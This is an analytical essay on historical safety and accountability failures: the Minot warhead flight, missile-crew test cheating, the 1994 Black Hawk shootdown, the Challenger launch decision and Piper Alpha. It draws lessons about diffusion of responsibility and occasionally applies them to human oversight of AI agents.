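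A shutdown is more like a launch when it could kill people or do lasting damage before anybody could reverse it. Examples might include switching off a system that balances a power grid or controls drug doses in intensive care, or deleting the only copy of a model. Requiring a second person makes sense in these cases because an attacker with one stolen password could otherwise cause the harm deliberately. But the need often depends on what happens after the shutdown. If staff can take over manually within seconds, a mistaken shutdown may be only a nuisance. The European Union's requirement that two people verify certain biometric identifications is closer to the launch rule than to a shutdown rule, since it restrains an action against somebody rather than a halt.

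The Air Force treats protective acts differently from launches. Its 2013 instruction lets people break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens personnel safety or weapon security. Its missile safety rules also allow people to deviate from them in an emergency, but never to use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A company that required two people for a dangerous shutdown could likewise let one person act alone if waiting for a second person would be worse, and ask for an explanation afterwards.

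### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. The crew was supposed to deliver twelve cruise missiles without warheads, on two racks called pylons. Staff at Minot had changed the plan and prepared a different pylon, but the handling team worked from a schedule that still listed the original one.

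Major General Douglas Raaberg's report for the Air Force, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, and the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describe the checks that should have revealed the mistake.

| Who should have checked | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
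| Crew opening the storage shelter | Identify the payload of every missile by shining a flashlight through a small window | Failed to complete the check before the pylon left |
| Tow crew | Identify the payloads before hooking up the trailer | Hooked it up without verifying them |
| Munitions control centre | Confirm the pylon's status before approving the move | Approved the move without checking |
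| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payloads on accepting the pylon | Did not follow the procedure |
| Navigator | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked one missile, on the pylon without warheads |

At the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), the Air Force counted five errors. It treated hooking up the trailer too early as a separate error and did not mention the crew chief. The Defense Science Board counted four missed verifications by four groups and left out the control centre.

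The first check required two people, but the investigators had trouble establishing who was supposed to do it. The airman whom Raaberg found to be in charge testified that he had assigned it to colleagues and that one of them had told him the pylon was good to go. A colleague denied that the check was his job and said he had never done it before. The pylon left 22 minutes after the shelter was opened, while the Defense Science Board said the full check took about 45 minutes.

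That morning, a maintenance supervisor told a colleague in weapons handling that the pylon had not been prepared. The colleague promised to get back to her, called the tow team, looked at another schedule and a whiteboard, and decided that the team was right. He never called her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had. The sources he checked contained the same scheduling error, so consulting several gave him no independent evidence.

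Raaberg's account of the munitions squadron seems to describe diffusion of responsibility. He wrote that, from the commander down to the supervisors of each shop, "they all assumed the other was doing their job." But there were other causes too, and some of the people involved might have made the same mistakes alone. The navigator testified to having been trained only to spot-check missiles, and the controller said he had not been trained to verify the status of pylons like this one. The Defense Science Board found that some staff didn't think "verify" meant a physical check.

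The belief that the missiles carried no warheads was a common cause of the failures, since it gave everyone a reason to relax. Failure was still avoidable. The munitions crew at Barksdale held the same false belief but followed the procedure anyway and found the warheads that evening. By then, the warheads had been gone for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, according to the committee chairman's statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

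Shortcuts had become normal well before the flight. To save time, crews had begun connecting trailers before the first check was finished. The bomber bases had stopped requiring a signed transfer with serial numbers each time a weapon passed between groups, although the Air Force still required one for land-based missiles. Two months before the flight, a two-person team at Minot failed an unannounced test of the same shelter procedures, and one member was on the team that removed the wrong pylon.

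The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts, including the commanders of Minot's bomb wing, maintenance group and munitions squadron, and of Barksdale's operations group. It also temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Before the flight, however, formal accountability had rested much further down the chain of command. The officer who kept the warhead accounts told Raaberg that he alone was accountable for them. Raaberg recommended giving the squadron and wing commanders formal custody as well.

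The Air Force called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. Senator John Warner pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the Air Force's own finding of a long decline in discipline, and he wanted witnesses to say whether the right people had been held accountable. The evidence supports his doubt. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, appointed by the defence secretary in 2008, reported that investigations had revealed a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline across the Air Force's nuclear work.

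### Cheating among missile crews

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drugs. The number of officers implicated grew from 34 to nearly a hundred, some of whom had not cheated but had known and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine commanders from their jobs, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

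The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used perfect scores to decide whom to promote. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said this had created a climate of undue stress and fear. Officers who could pass honestly still had a reason to cheat, and reporting a colleague would have harmed someone they might sit beside on their next shift.

The two-person rule depends on each officer being able to detect the other's mistakes, and the cheating weakened the evidence that they could. If two officers copy the same wrong answer, they may later agree on the same wrong action. The cheating did not show that crews were incompetent, since they also had to prove their skills in a simulator and most passed when the Air Force retested the missile force. The silence of officers who knew about the cheating is perhaps more worrying, because the rule also relies on people to report a colleague they can no longer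 trust.

### When more safeguards make things worse

Sagan's 2004 article on nuclear guards describes three ways in which such arrangements can backfire. One is that an added safeguard may itself cause the disaster, as when a new guard is a thief's accomplice. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one accomplice, and a site with a hundred has almost a 10% chance. Similarly, in 1966 a metal plate added as a safety feature inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

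Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which guards do less because they rely on one another. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels well protected takes more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation did not support this third mechanism, but Minot may be an example of it. The Air Force allowed bases to store missiles with and without warheads in the same shelter and relied on labels and checks to tell them apart, because they looked alike from outside. At Minot, the label had been reduced to a sheet of paper. Separate shelters would have made the mix-up much less likely, but the investigations don't establish that the Air Force allowed mixed storage because it trusted the checks.

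The two-person rule partly solves the problem of accomplices. A larger staff is more likely to include an untrustworthy person, but that person can't do much without a partner. The rule protects less against shirking, as Minot showed, and not at all against a mistake that both people share.

Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations are more optimistic about redundancy. In 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described how overlapping checks helped US aircraft carrier crews land planes safely, and how even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations. This is evidence that people can stay vigilant together. But carrier crews can see the danger and practise constantly, whereas nuclear crews spend years guarding against events that almost never happen.

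Sagan argued that officials can't count an extra guard as extra safety without considering how that guard will affect the others. He did not claim that redundancy always fails. The Minot incident supports both sides to some extent, since several checks failed together but another check by a different crew at a different base caught the mistake. The independence and discipline of the checks seem to have mattered more than their number.

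### Submarine B-59 and Stanislav Petrov

People often cite two Cold War stories when arguing about how many people should control a dangerous decision. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, two wanted to, and Vasili Arkhipov refused.

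The evidence for that vote is weak. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, couldn't reach Moscow and furiously ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's written account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. The commander of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov himself said the danger came later, when low-flying US aircraft fired near the submarine after it had surfaced. The commanders' memories also conflict on whether they could have fired without permission from Moscow. The story is reasonable evidence that colleagues can calm a captain under extreme stress, but it does little to show that a formal three-person rule prevented a nuclear war.

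On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated one US missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, a decision for which he needed nobody's consent. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

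Petrov could not have launched anything, and how close the world came to war is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. Others in the chain of command might have reached the same conclusion he did, but if he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to find the error.

People remember both stories because they ended well, so the stories can't show how often an extra officer restrains a colleague or how often a lone officer judges correctly. They are also a weaker analogy for a shutdown than for a launch. Petrov saw an alarming but ambiguous signal, decided the warning system was wrong, and advised against treating the signal as real. An operator who reasoned the same way about an alert from an AI agent would leave the agent running.

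## The Black Hawk shootdown and the Challenger launch

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Unlike Petrov, who had to judge an ambiguous warning by himself, several people on a US radar plane shared the chance to prevent the mistaken attack, and none of them took it. The radar crew knew that the helicopters had taken off, and an officer on the plane had the authority to call off the fighters.

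Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He examined it at three levels: why the pilots misidentified the helicopters, why the radar crew failed to intervene, and why the army and air force had not coordinated their flights. He then proposed a single process that connects all three.

### Two helicopters in a no-fly zone

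The United States and its allies had closed the airspace over northern Iraq to Iraqi aircraft to protect the Kurds living there. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, a radar plane called an AWACS circled over Turkey to direct friendly aircraft, warn them of threats and identify unknown ones. Fighters had to search the zone before anyone else entered it. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that the helicopters were exempt because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the border, but that nobody had told the fighter pilots.

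That morning the helicopters stopped at Zakhu, and their crews then radioed the radar plane's crew that they were leaving for a place code-named Lima. The controller who took the call didn't know that Lima meant Irbil, a city deep inside the zone, and he didn't look it up. Mountains soon blocked the helicopters' signals. When the lead F-15 pilot reported detecting something low and slow, the radar crew replied that they had no contact there. He reported it again, and a controller confirmed the contact but didn't suggest that it might be friendly. The helicopter crews heard none of this because they were on a different radio frequency.

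The fighters' electronic identification equipment got no steady friendly reply, for reasons investigators never established, so both pilots flew past to look. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds, decided he was seeing Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot was a captain, and the wingman was his squadron commander. The wingman's answer made the lead pilot more confident but gave him no new evidence. If the wingman had been unsure and said so, they could have made another pass.

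### Who could have warned the fighters

The radar crew divided its work partly by area and partly by type of aircraft.

| Person on the radar plane | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| En-route controller | Direct friendly aircraft to and from the zone | Kept the helicopters under his control and thought they were near the border |
| Zone controller | Direct friendly aircraft inside the zone | Never took over the helicopters |
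| Surveillance officer | Supervise the identification of other aircraft | Sent the senior director a query about the helicopters' stray symbol |
| Senior director | Supervise the controllers | Did not answer, and the query vanished from his screen after 60 seconds |
| Mission crew commander | Supervise the whole crew | Gave the fighters no warning |
| Command officer | Watch over the wider operation, with authority to stop an attack | Heard the fighters' conversation but did not intervene |
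| Two experienced advisers | Help the newly arrived crew | One was taking a break, and the other had gone to read and nap |

In an opinion reprinted by GAO, the president of the Air Force accident board found that the crew commander, the senior director and both controllers had access to electronic signals showing friendly aircraft near the reported contact, but found no evidence that anyone in the group had noticed them. According to GAO, these signals began to appear about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes and then were continuous for two. During the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

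The written procedure required the en-route controller to hand over aircraft when they entered the zone. Helicopters usually stayed near the border, and radar crews had stopped handing them over, probably because two hand-overs for each short visit seemed wasteful. As a result, the controller directing the fighters wasn't tracking the helicopters. Snook partly blames a faulty computer terminal that had separated the two controllers, who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because crews skipped the hand-over even when the controllers sat together.

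Surveillance staff and the controllers also disagreed about who was responsible for unknown aircraft. Surveillance staff told investigators they were responsible only for the area south of the zone, while the controllers said surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. The regulations supported the controllers. But a controller was responsible for a friendly helicopter and surveillance for an unknown one, and nobody had yet established which this was.

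An alert about an AI agent could fall into the same gap. If engineers handle malfunctions and security analysts handle attacks, each team may wait to learn whether the problem is theirs. One way to avoid this is to make whoever receives the alert responsible for it until someone else explicitly accepts it.

### The officer who could have called off the attack

The command officer, whose formal title was Airborne Command Element, represented the director of operations on the plane. Standing orders required pilots to tell him about any attempt to intercept an unidentified aircraft. The F-15 pilots didn't report to him directly, but he heard them talking to the controller. He testified that he was considering whether the contact was an Iraqi trap, didn't think the pilots had committed to an attack, and had no idea they would act so quickly.

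The command officer had the authority to stop an intercept, although the accident board's report repeated a former commander's statement that he had no authority. About a week before the shootdown, the command officer on duty had ordered F-15s to abandon an intercept. The pilots at first ignored him, and that evening some of them questioned whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations commended him and told the F-15 squadron's representative that the command officer's word was final. The pilots' complaints show that using this authority could be unpopular even when senior officers supported it, but GAO does not establish that the complaints made anyone hesitate on 14 April.

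The orders were meant to slow an encounter so that headquarters had time to check it. They depended on the pilots asking for guidance, and the officer who could have stopped the attack was waiting for them to ask. An overseer who waits for an AI agent to request approval could make the same mistake, with even less time to correct it. For irreversible actions, blocking the agent until somebody approves is safer than relying on a person to interrupt it.

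### Everyone's job and nobody's

Snook attributes much of the crew's silence to diffusion of responsibility. He titles his discussion "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is" (as listed by the bookseller Fishpond) and calls the belief that extra people add safety the "fallacy of social redundancy". Having several supervisors and advisers above the controllers could have made the plane seem well protected, and each may have relied on the others.

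The comparison with the bystander experiments is imperfect. The students who heard a seizure knew there was an emergency, whereas the radar crew apparently didn't realise that the fighters were approaching friendly helicopters. People can also fail to act because a duty seems to be someone else's, yet feel no less obliged to perform their own. The crew was also poorly prepared. Its members were working together for the first time and had completed only one of two required simulator sessions. Their commander was not currently qualified and had flown only one mission in the previous three months.

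A controller working alone would have taken the helicopters' departure call and heard the fighters report an unknown contact, and might have connected the two. But that person would also have had to direct dozens of aircraft, and could easily have lost track of the helicopters. Making one controller responsible for both the helicopters and the fighters near them would have kept the relevant facts together without requiring that person to direct all the other aircraft.

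### Practical drift

Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the process that connects his three levels. The book's jacket defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It begins when planners write rules for units that may need to depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem cumbersome and each unit adapts them to its own work. The new habits work until an unusual situation makes the units depend on one another again, and each unit then acts as if the others still followed the original rules.

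Several such habits combined over Iraq. Radar crews had stopped handing over helicopters. Inside the zone, helicopter crews stayed on the radio frequency meant for outside it. They also routinely used the outside identification code, and nobody told them this was wrong. The daily flight orders gave no definite times for the helicopters. The overall commander flew with an F-16 squadron that received the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed every squadron did, but the head of that squadron had gone out of his way to get them. This made the squadron's pilots safer, but it also made it harder for the commander to notice that other squadrons lacked the schedules.

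The process can be hard to notice because the adapted routine works so well. GAO quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, as saying that the operation had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident. Those hours were evidence that the routine worked when helicopters stayed near the border, but gave little indication of what would happen when they went further.

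Practical drift explains more of the case than diffusion does, since it covers the radios, the flight orders and the missing hand-over. It doesn't explain why the pilots hurried. Officials told GAO that rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown, had grown intense, and that two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The helicopters posed no threat and were so slow that the fighters could have left, refueled and returned before the helicopters could escape.

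### Who faced punishment

On the day of the shootdown, the task force began a safety investigation, which promises witnesses confidentiality. The defence secretary ordered an accident investigation instead, which made more information public and preserved evidence for disciplinary action but gave witnesses a reason to protect themselves. Leveson and colleagues report that the pilots' explanations changed significantly within a week, and they warn that the threat of prosecution makes it impossible to reconstruct some of the confusion on the radar plane. Any estimate of how much responsibility diffused among the crew therefore depends partly on testimony from people who had reason to deny that a task was theirs.

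The armed forces investigated 14 officers. Only the senior director stood trial, for dereliction of duty, and the court-martial acquitted him. One other officer received a formal reprimand as a punishment without trial, nine received administrative letters of varying severity, and three faced no action. The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but dropped the charges. He and the lead pilot both received reprimands.

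In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff found that some officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He wrote critical letters for seven officers' records. He also barred the two pilots from flying, and three of the radar crew from controlling aircraft, for at least three years.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Nobody on the radar plane spoke up, whereas several people did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead anyway. The launch decision was about whether to allow an action rather than whether to stop one, so the cautious choice was to do nothing.

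Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, a joint in the right booster failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, and all seven people aboard died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how the objections to launching failed to reach the officials in charge.

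The previous afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had shown the worst leakage of hot gas past a seal. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and make it slower to seal the joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared cold rubber to a brick pushed into a crack and warm rubber to a sponge.

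Thirty-four people from NASA and Thiokol took part in a teleconference that evening. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and the company's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Another Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by their recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

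Thiokol therefore had an effective veto, much as it would under a rule requiring everyone to agree before a launch. If the company had repeated its refusal, the launch would probably not have gone ahead that morning. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private.

The discussion lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. The company's senior vice president, Jerald Mason, said management had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Kilminster read out their reasons when the teleconference resumed. A Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

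That silence was misleading, because Boisjoly still opposed the launch but thought he had done all he could. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had not joined the private discussion, and he argued again for a delay after the call ended. Asking a group whether anyone objects makes silence count as consent, even from people who have already lost the argument. Asking each engineer by name for a yes or no would have made their opposition hard to miss.

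### What the launch officials never heard

NASA's formal review had four levels: the contractors, Marshall's project managers, the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. Early that evening, a Marshall deputy had recommended that somebody alert Aldrich. Reinartz later acknowledged that he had decided not to.

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich late that night. The written launch rules required a discussion of the weather in the recovery area, so they told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that no written launch rule covered the temperature of the joint and that the project managers had resolved the issue at their own level.

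Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard early the next morning that some Thiokol staff had been worried but that everyone now agreed. He assumed he did not need to tell Aldrich or Moore, since he wasn't part of their reporting channel. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch site told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

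Adding levels of review can make a warning less likely to reach the person who decides. Suppose an engineer's objection must pass through three managers, and each independently forwards 80% of serious objections. Only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would arrive, and a fourth manager would reduce this to 41%. Extra reviewers can catch more problems if they all see the original evidence, but if they see only what the previous reviewer forwarded, each adds another place for the warning to stop.

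An AI company's release process could have the same weakness if evaluators report to a product manager who summarises their findings for executives. The company could let any evaluator bypass the manager and send a written objection directly to the final decision-maker, but executives would then have to sort through more false alarms.

### Proving that it would fail

Before an ordinary launch, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that before the Challenger launch, his team instead tried and failed to prove to Marshall that the motor would not work. He said he did not realise until days later that the roles had switched.

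Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out during Boisjoly's testimony that five similar joints did not fail. A modest chance of failure at each joint can still make a launch reckless. If each of six joints independently had a 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail on about 26% of launches, yet no engineer could prove that a particular joint would fail.

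The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been. Someone on the call pointed out that hot gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F, which made temperature look less important. The pattern was clearer when the Rogers Commission later included flights without O-ring damage. Every launch below 61°F had shown damage, but only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature had. The group had this information but had not put it together, so this failure owed more to poor analysis than to reluctance to speak.

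A similar reversal occurred the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, but it never used the usual words "no-go". A NASA engineering director did not take this as an objection to launching. The ice did not cause the accident. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but it also thought NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

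Managers could shift the burden of proof in the same way during an argument about shutting down an AI agent. They might ask a worried engineer to prove that the agent is dangerous, when they should ask its operators for evidence that it is safe to leave running. Organizations need to settle the standard of proof before an incident, because a group under pressure may not notice that the standard has changed.

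### Normalised deviance, pressure or misconduct

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a gradual normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept results that its original standards would have treated as warning signs. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, judged the risk acceptable and allowed another launch. Each successful flight then became evidence for accepting slightly more damage next time. Vaughan rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

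Practical drift is also gradual, but it works differently. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, units had lost track of how other units had changed their routines. Before the Challenger launch, the people responsible for the O-rings knew about the damage and repeatedly discussed it, but they had agreed on an explanation that made it seem tolerable.

Normalisation can also stop people from passing on information. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its staff did not log it in the system that would have alerted him to it. In 1985 the project placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to a seal, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the restriction or the waivers.

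The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy recalled objecting that a 53°F limit might prevent any launch until April, though he said people had quoted him out of context. Boisjoly felt the managers were under great pressure to launch.

Vaughan argues that the pressure had become part of everyday work, and that Marshall's managers thought they were following the rules. Mulloy's telephone call to Aldrich fits her account well. So does the fact that NASA had postponed the launch the day before because of crosswinds, which suggests that its managers would accept a delay when a recognised limit required one. But Aldrich said that programme rules required managers to report critical problems to him, so they probably did not follow the rules as fully as Vaughan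 suggests.

Normalisation explains why NASA was still flying with a defective joint in January 1986, and why experienced managers found the engineers' fears unconvincing. Pressure from NASA, their customer, better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their minds within half an hour without significant new evidence that launching in the cold was safe. There is little evidence that anyone knowingly accepted a probable disaster, but withholding the dispute from Aldrich was a serious failure whatever the motive.

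The two accounts overlap more than their reputations suggest. The Rogers Commission also described how managers first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication on the night before the launch.

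### How much diffusion explains

Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the Challenger launch than of the shootdown. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing after it became uncomfortable, and McDonald told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. About ten engineers attended Thiokol's private discussion, and Boisjoly recalled that only he and Thompson vigorously opposed the launch throughout. The others may have left the argument to them, but they may also have been afraid, less certain, or convinced that further objections were useless.

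Responsibility diffusion probably had a larger effect among the managers. Hardy could rely on Thiokol to refuse if the danger was serious, while Thiokol's managers could be reassured by Marshall's confidence. Lucas then treated the agreement between Thiokol and Marshall as a reason not to worry. The two organisations' approvals were not independent, because each organisation had influenced the other.

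The two accidents therefore call for different remedies. Making one person clearly responsible for the unknown contact might have prevented the shootdown. Making one person responsible for the O-ring decision would have done little to protect Challenger's crew, because Reinartz already knew that it was his decision whether to escalate the dispute. The engineers needed a way to raise their objections directly with the launch officials, and a rule that doubt was enough to postpone the flight.

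### The problem of many hands

Both inquiries had to decide whom to hold responsible for an outcome that no single person had produced. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

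Thompson's problem arises mainly after the event, when other people try to assign responsibility, whereas diffusion affects how people behave beforehand. One can occur without the other. Boisjoly clearly felt responsible for preventing the launch, but this did not make it easier to divide the blame among everyone else.

After the shootdown, the reasons for excusing one officer often involved another officer's actions. The officer who examined the radar crew's conduct advised against homicide charges because the pilots' mistake was an independent and unforeseeable cause of the deaths. The investigator in the wingman's case recommended dropping the charges because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman gave his unclear answer, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters. The accident board's president concluded that the lead pilot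 had followed the rules for using force. Each argument may have been legally sound, but together they meant that no one was convicted over the 26 deaths.

Thompson argues for judging each official by what that person contributed, knew or should have known, and was free to do. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that would make Moore responsible for a warning that his subordinates never gave him. He also rejects blaming the whole organisation, because that spreads responsibility so widely that it may not affect anyone's conduct. By Thompson's standard, Moore's ignorance excuses him only if he could not reasonably have found out, and Reinartz must answer for deciding not to tell Aldrich even though others also kept quiet.

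This method needs reliable evidence of what each person knew. If every participant in the teleconference had recorded a decision and a reason, the engineers' objections could have reached Moore before the launch, and investigators would have depended less on memory. But people who expect others to judge their answers may word them cautiously. A statement like Rockwell's, that it could not assure a safe flight, can protect a company from blame without stopping a launch. The form should therefore require each person to answer "go" or "no-go".

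## Authority to stop work on oil platforms and to call for help in hospitals

The Thiokol engineers wanted to prevent a launch but had no power to do so. On the night of 6 July 1988, the managers of two North Sea oil platforms had the power to stop feeding a fire on a third platform, but one of them took about an hour to use it.

### Oil for a burning platform

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen and sent its oil ashore through a pipeline it shared with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Occidental ran Piper and Claymore, and Texaco ran Tartan. Gas pipelines also connected the three. On the evening of the disaster, one of Piper's pumps failed, and the crew apparently started the spare, unaware that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Flammable liquid leaked out and ignited. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

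Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, give the approximate times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion on Piper, followed by an oil fire |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan ruptures on Piper, releasing about three tonnes a second |
| 22:40 | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | A second gas line ruptures, killing two rescuers and the six men they had just pulled from the sea |
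| 23:00 | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore ruptures |

The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) puts Claymore's stop slightly earlier, 55 minutes after the first explosion.

The other platforms' oil mattered because an emergency valve on Piper's export line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil on its way to shore could flow back to the broken pipe on Piper, which was an easier route. The oil flooded one floor, spilled onto the floor below and burned there, and the flames hit the gas lines directly until the lines ruptured.

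### Why the managers kept producing

People on the other platforms could see Piper burning but did not feel empowered to stop without an instruction from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises Cullen's report, adds that the managers knew Piper had a problem but not how severe it was. They assumed somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary. The first explosion had cut off Piper's communications, so the people best placed to tell them could not.

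BTW Media's account of the inquiry is more critical of Claymore's manager. He knew that Piper was in a major emergency, but he kept producing while he checked pressures and waited for clearer authority, although some of his staff urged him to stop. He also telephoned Occidental's office in Aberdeen. A steady pressure reading may have led him to think that none of his oil was escaping. On Tartan, staff did not at first realise that their production could affect the fire.

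Since 1971, British law had made each platform's manager responsible for safety on board and let him take whatever measures an emergency there required. The popular account that the managers lacked permission to stop therefore understates their formal authority. It was less clear how the law applied to an emergency on another platform, but each manager controlled his own production. Cullen found that Claymore should have stopped production earlier, at the latest when the scale of the 22:20 rupture was clear.

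A needless shutdown would have been expensive, since restarting production could take days. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* argues that people in the industry could not contemplate stopping because the losses would surely end the career of whoever decided to do it. This is a commentator's interpretation of the managers' motives, which are hard to establish. If it is right, each manager faced a harsh version of the volunteer's dilemma, in which he expected to lose his career by stopping while people on another platform got most of the benefit.

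Reluctance to stop production had already affected Piper itself. Rae, who worked on Piper, told a National Academies workshop that the platform typically shut down for three to six weeks in summer while workers tested the safety valves. In 1988, he said, oil demand and income were too high for Occidental to consider a shutdown, so workers did this work while the platform was producing.

Lack of preparation probably mattered at least as much as money. Nobody had trained the managers to respond to such an emergency on another platform. Cullen had a strong impression that senior staff on both Claymore and Tartan were unprepared for what they faced. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Piper's workers and management were not adequately prepared for a major emergency, according to Hansard (1990). The platform had held no full-scale shutdown drill in three years.

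Larken (1995), a retired rear admiral who trained platform managers, describes in *Practical Emergency Management* how hard the change of role can be. He observed that managers spend most days trying to produce efficiently and may deal with a major emergency once or twice in a career, or never. In exercises, some denied there was a problem or busied themselves with trivia. Cullen also thought the job demanded an ability to command that ordinary management posts don't require.

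The managers' expectation that someone on Piper or onshore would decide looks like diffusion of responsibility. But a manager who doesn't know that his oil is reaching the fire has little reason to stop the flow, even if he feels fully responsible. A clear rule would have helped with both problems. BTW Media suggests that when a connected platform has lost command and has a major fire, the other platforms should stop feeding the network unless another action is demonstrably safer. Under that rule, the silence from Piper that kept the managers waiting in 1988 would have been a reason to stop.

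### Twenty minutes in which stopping might have helped

Macleod and Richardson judge that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that releasing the gas from the pipelines almost certainly would not have. The lines held so much gas that emptying them would have taken days. They write that Piper was doomed once the first line ruptured at 22:20. The managers therefore had about 20 minutes in which a shutdown might have saved the platform, or less if the oil already on the deck could have burned long enough to break the gas line.

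Claymore's last 40 minutes of production probably did less damage than its first 20. Stopping production at 22:20 might still have delayed the later ruptures and given people more time to escape, but Cullen did not find that an earlier shutdown would certainly have kept the gas lines from failing or saved the platform. The delay was a serious mistake, but saying it caused the 167 deaths would be an overstatement.

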